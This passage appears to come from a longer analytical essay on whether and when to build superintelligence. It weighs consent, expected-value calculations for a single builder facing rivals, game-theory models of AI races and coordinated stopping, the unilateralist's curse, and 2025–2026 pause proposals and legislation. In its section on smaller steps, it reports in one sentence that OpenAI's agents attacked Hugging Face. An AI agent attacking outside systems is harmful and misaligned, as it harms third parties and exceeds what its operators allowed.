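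Häggström says that polls suggest a "silent majority", at least in the West, for slowing the race to superintelligence, citing press reports on public opinion in the United States and Britain. This is evidence that the companies lack the consent he wants. But a person can want slower development, or stricter rules, and still accept a launch once the risk is low enough. Polls in two rich countries are also weak evidence of what people in poor countries want. To find out what people would accept, pollsters would have to tell them the risk, the likely benefits and how long the alternative would take, and many people would doubt the figures.

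The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent for risking everyone's lives, but not a very reassuring one. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but they still wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and nobody had asked the rest of humanity. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people who made the decision did not, so the good result does not show that they were entitled to take the risk.

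The main objection to requiring consent is that people who die during a delay have not agreed to it either. About 62 million people die every year. Bostrom reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's slogan, saying that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". A dying person who wanted to take the gamble would have as much reason to complain about a ban as a healthy person would about a launch.

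One objection to the expected-value test is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. A company that launched a fatal superintelligence would have caused the deaths, whereas a company that declined to build one would not have caused the deaths from aging that a superintelligence might have prevented. This distinction is less convincing when a government stops everyone else from building, because a government that banned a cure people were ready to provide would share responsibility for the deaths that followed. But unlike an ordinary cure, a superintelligence would also endanger people who had refused the risk, and a ban would protect them.

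Individual consent is impossible for either choice, so it is fairer to compare a collective decision to launch with a collective decision to wait. Voters who choose to wait can vote again the next year with better information, which they could not do after a launch that goes wrong. This is a good reason to require a larger majority for launching than for waiting. The reason is weaker if a temporary ban is likely to become permanent, and people who die before the next vote will not benefit from the chance to vote again.

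## When others would build it anyway

Companies and governments each decide for themselves whether to build superintelligence, and each can stop only its own project. For humanity as a whole, the alternative to building now is that nobody builds now, but for a single company it is whatever its rivals do without it, which may be worse. A company could therefore be right to build and also right to wish that everyone would stop.

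### What one builder's restraint achieves

Suppose that if a company abstains, there is a 90% chance that a rival launches a superintelligence, and that such a launch has a 50% risk of catastrophe. If there is no risk when nobody launches, abstaining carries a 45% risk (0.9 × 50%). The company thinks it could launch first at a 40% risk, which would make building safer than abstaining. But by joining the race, the company makes everyone hurry. If that adds ten percentage points to its own risk, building carries a 50% risk and abstaining is safer.

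The next table puts values on these choices. As before, success is worth 100 and catastrophe 0. If everyone waits, the outcome is worth 90, because people would probably build superintelligence later and more safely.

| What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Everyone waits | 90 |
| The company builds at 40% risk | 60 |
| The company abstains and a rival may build | 54 |
| The company builds and the race raises its risk to 50% | 50 |

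Without the extra haste, the company does better to build than to abstain, although both are far worse than if everyone waited.

The argument for building fails if the rival is less likely to launch than the company thinks. If the rival's chance of launching is 70% instead of 90%, abstaining carries a 35% risk, which is lower than the 40% risk of the company building. People have overestimated rivals before. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. He told nobody, though he assumed that others had noticed too. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he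 had overestimated the German threat.

The company also has to be safer than its rival, and every developer can believe this about itself. If two companies each put their own risk at 40% and the other's at 50%, at least one of them is wrong. The difference in risk must also be large enough to outweigh the chance that nobody launches if the company abstains. Someone who puts the rival's risk at 99% and the company's at 95% should want the company to abstain, because a 10% chance that nobody launches brings the overall risk down to 89%.

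Finally, the company has to launch first, and its success has to end the danger. If it has only an even chance of launching first, and the rival otherwise launches at 50% risk, the total risk is 45%, the same as if the company had stayed out. If the company launches first but the rival still has a 90% chance of launching afterwards, the total risk is 67%.

Anthropic has called its strategy "a calculated bet" in a passage that Lawfare quotes. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. He also thinks a careful company can make its rivals safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down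 which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

This effect could make the argument hold even for a company that may not launch first. Suppose the company has an even chance of launching first, at 40% risk, and its example lowers its rival's risk from 50% to 35%. The overall risk is then 37.5%, compared with 45% if the company abstains. But if the race adds ten points to both companies' risks, the overall risk is 47.5%. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but he doesn't estimate either effect, and outsiders can't easily tell which is larger.

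He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The counterfactual argument doesn't require a company to stop in that case, because the company can think its own launch is very dangerous and still expect a rival's to be worse.

So far we have assumed that the company cares only about humanity as a whole. If it instead values a rival's success at only 50, because the rival would get the profits or the power, it values abstaining at 31.5 and would build at any risk below about 69%. A government might reason this way about a hostile state, and would then build even when its entry made a catastrophe more likely.

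### How a race wears away precautions

The ten points of added risk in the example are invented. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competitors would give up under simple assumptions. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more than cutting safety.

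A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which it does one time in n. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing its own safety level, when

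s × e / µ = 1 / n

The risk of disaster is 1 − s, which is

1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero if µ is at least e × n. The table shows the risk when µ is 1, along with the results when teams know more about capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
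| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead.

In the model, a careful company that joins a race to make it safer would help little and could make it more dangerous. With full enmity between teams and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%, because all three take fewer precautions. If the newcomer took every precaution and the other two didn't react, it would win only about 4% of the time and lower the risk to about 48%.

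These percentages are not forecasts, because the teams in the model choose their precautions once and can't leave the race or make an agreement. The assumption of full enmity also seems too pessimistic for companies, whose leaders would presumably rather lose to a competitor than die, though it may be more realistic for rival states.

### Stopping only if the others stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why.

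In one model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Development raises a firm's profits at its rival's expense, but it also carries a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk lasts until both have stopped. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue as long as the yearly percentage gain in its profits from development exceeds the yearly risk of disaster. For example, if another year would add about 20% to profits and the yearly risk is 5%, the firm continues.

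If two firms racing to build superintelligence can each see immediately when the other stops, the race ends before they go too far, because either firm can stop knowing that the other will follow. If detection is fast but not immediate, the race still ends, but the firms go somewhat too far because each would rather stop second. If detection is slow, the first firm to stop may fall a long way behind before its rival finds out, so both may keep going until there is a disaster.

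Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that suspect their rival may never stop. If trust is low enough, they always race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. If trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop very probably will. Faster detection can at first make an agreement harder at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

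Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would keep racing even if it knew that the others had stopped, so an agreement would need penalties. Hassabis's and Amodei's answers fit Fudenberg and Koh's account better. If they meant what they said, reliable proof that the others had stopped might be enough without penalties. Such proof makes a race safer, whereas knowledge of rivals' *capabilities* makes it more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

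But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Even with perfect monitoring, they might stop much later than the people they endanger would want.

### The most optimistic builder decides

A launch can also be too likely even when every builder cares only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several actors can launch alone, the decision rests with whoever has the highest estimate of the launch's value, and that actor has probably overestimated it.

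Suppose the true value of launching is −1, and each actor's estimate has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An actor launches if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. This happens 16% of the time. If N actors judge independently, the probability that at least one of them launches is

1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ

| Independent actors | Probability that at least one wrongly launches |
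|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

If one of the ten actors promises never to launch, the probability of a launch falls only from 82% to 79%. So each actor can truthfully say that its own restraint would make little difference, even though restraint by all ten would prevent the mistake.

The 82% figure assumes that developers make independent errors. AI developers read the same research and hire from one another, so they probably share many of their mistakes. If they all made exactly the same error, a launch would be no more likely with ten developers than with one. The real situation is somewhere between these two cases. Commercial motives, which the model leaves out, would make a launch more likely.

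One of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for each actor to ask what the launch would be worth if everyone else had judged it a bad idea, and to require a more favourable estimate before going ahead. In one version of their model, four actors should each launch only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. When the true value is −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance of a mistaken launch from 50% to about 9%. When the true value is +1, at least one actor still launches 94% of the time.

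A majority vote works even better in the example with a true value of −1. If five actors each decide alone, at least one wrongly launches 58% of the time, but a majority is wrong only 3% of the time. However, Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought an initiative was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. A vote among the companies able to build superintelligence would leave out everyone who decided against trying.

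Giving everyone a veto produces the opposite mistake, blocking launches that would be good. If a launch has a true value of +1 and any of ten actors can block it, at least one would do so 82% of the time. An international ban that could be lifted only by unanimous agreement could therefore last too long.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general approval. Bostrom and colleagues take this defense seriously because much progress came from dissidents and a vote among officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have kept them secret. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than those who failed, such as the landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859.

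The unilateralist's curse doesn't directly apply to a company that thinks a rival will launch anyway. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, while the company thinks its own launch would be safer. But the company should treat that belief with the same caution, because the companies that most overestimate their own safety are the most likely to join the race.

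### Calls for a halt and for a slower pace

An agreement changes one builder's calculation by making a rival's launch less likely. In the first example, the rival has a 90% chance of launching and abstaining is worth 54, so the company does better to build at any risk below 46%. If an agreement cut the chance of a rival's launch to 20%, abstaining would be worth 82 and the limit would fall to 18%. A company facing a 40% risk would then do better to abstain.

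The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signers, including five Nobel laureates. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also reports a US poll in which 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, and only 5% supported unregulated development.

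A prohibition that held would raise the baseline, S, but the one-sentence statement contains no plan for enforcing one. Although people could choose this higher baseline together, a company that stops today can't expect it.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI research. Simon Willison reports 1,324 signers, including Amodei and Pachocki. The signers warned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), Mowshowitz stresses that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slower pace now. If the signers are right, S is low today, and their proposal is a way to raise it.

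Companies may also need the government's help because antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to a pause, as Felstead (2026) warned after Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified one in June. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down, and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown.

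Since then, governments and companies have taken some smaller steps. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, so it does little to assure one company that another would stop.

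In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. The government could also block training or releases. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself.

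Amodei's baseline is a slower launch rather than a halt. If there are five more generations of models before superintelligence, a 75-day wait for each adds about a year. That would lower a 40% risk to 36% if safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year, or to 20% if it removes half. The waits would therefore be most useful if researchers learned a lot from each finished model. Together, they are still short compared with the 9.4-year wait that was best for people alive today in one of Bostrom's examples.

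David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies would use the rules for their own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the suspicion that the companies want to block new competitors. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

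The rules could reduce the risk whatever the companies' motives. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, cutting the number of teams from five to two at full enmity lowers the risk from 80% to 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, so keeping out competitors could make the race safer. Keeping them out would also concentrate power, which could make success worth less. That concentration of power is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write the rules.

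*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A day later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. The other companies may not support Amodei's plan, but their requests are some evidence that they would accept limits that also applied to their rivals.

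Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips, and he welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

A national law could be worthwhile even before an international agreement. Suppose that if one American company abstains, there is an 80% chance that another American company launches and, independently, a 50% chance that a Chinese one does. The chance of at least one launch is 90%, as in the first example. A law that cut the chance of an American launch to 10% would lower the total to 55%. Abstaining would then be worth 68, and the company should build only if its own risk were below 32%. But if the law gave Chinese developers time to catch up and raised their chance of launching to 90%,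 the total would be 91%.
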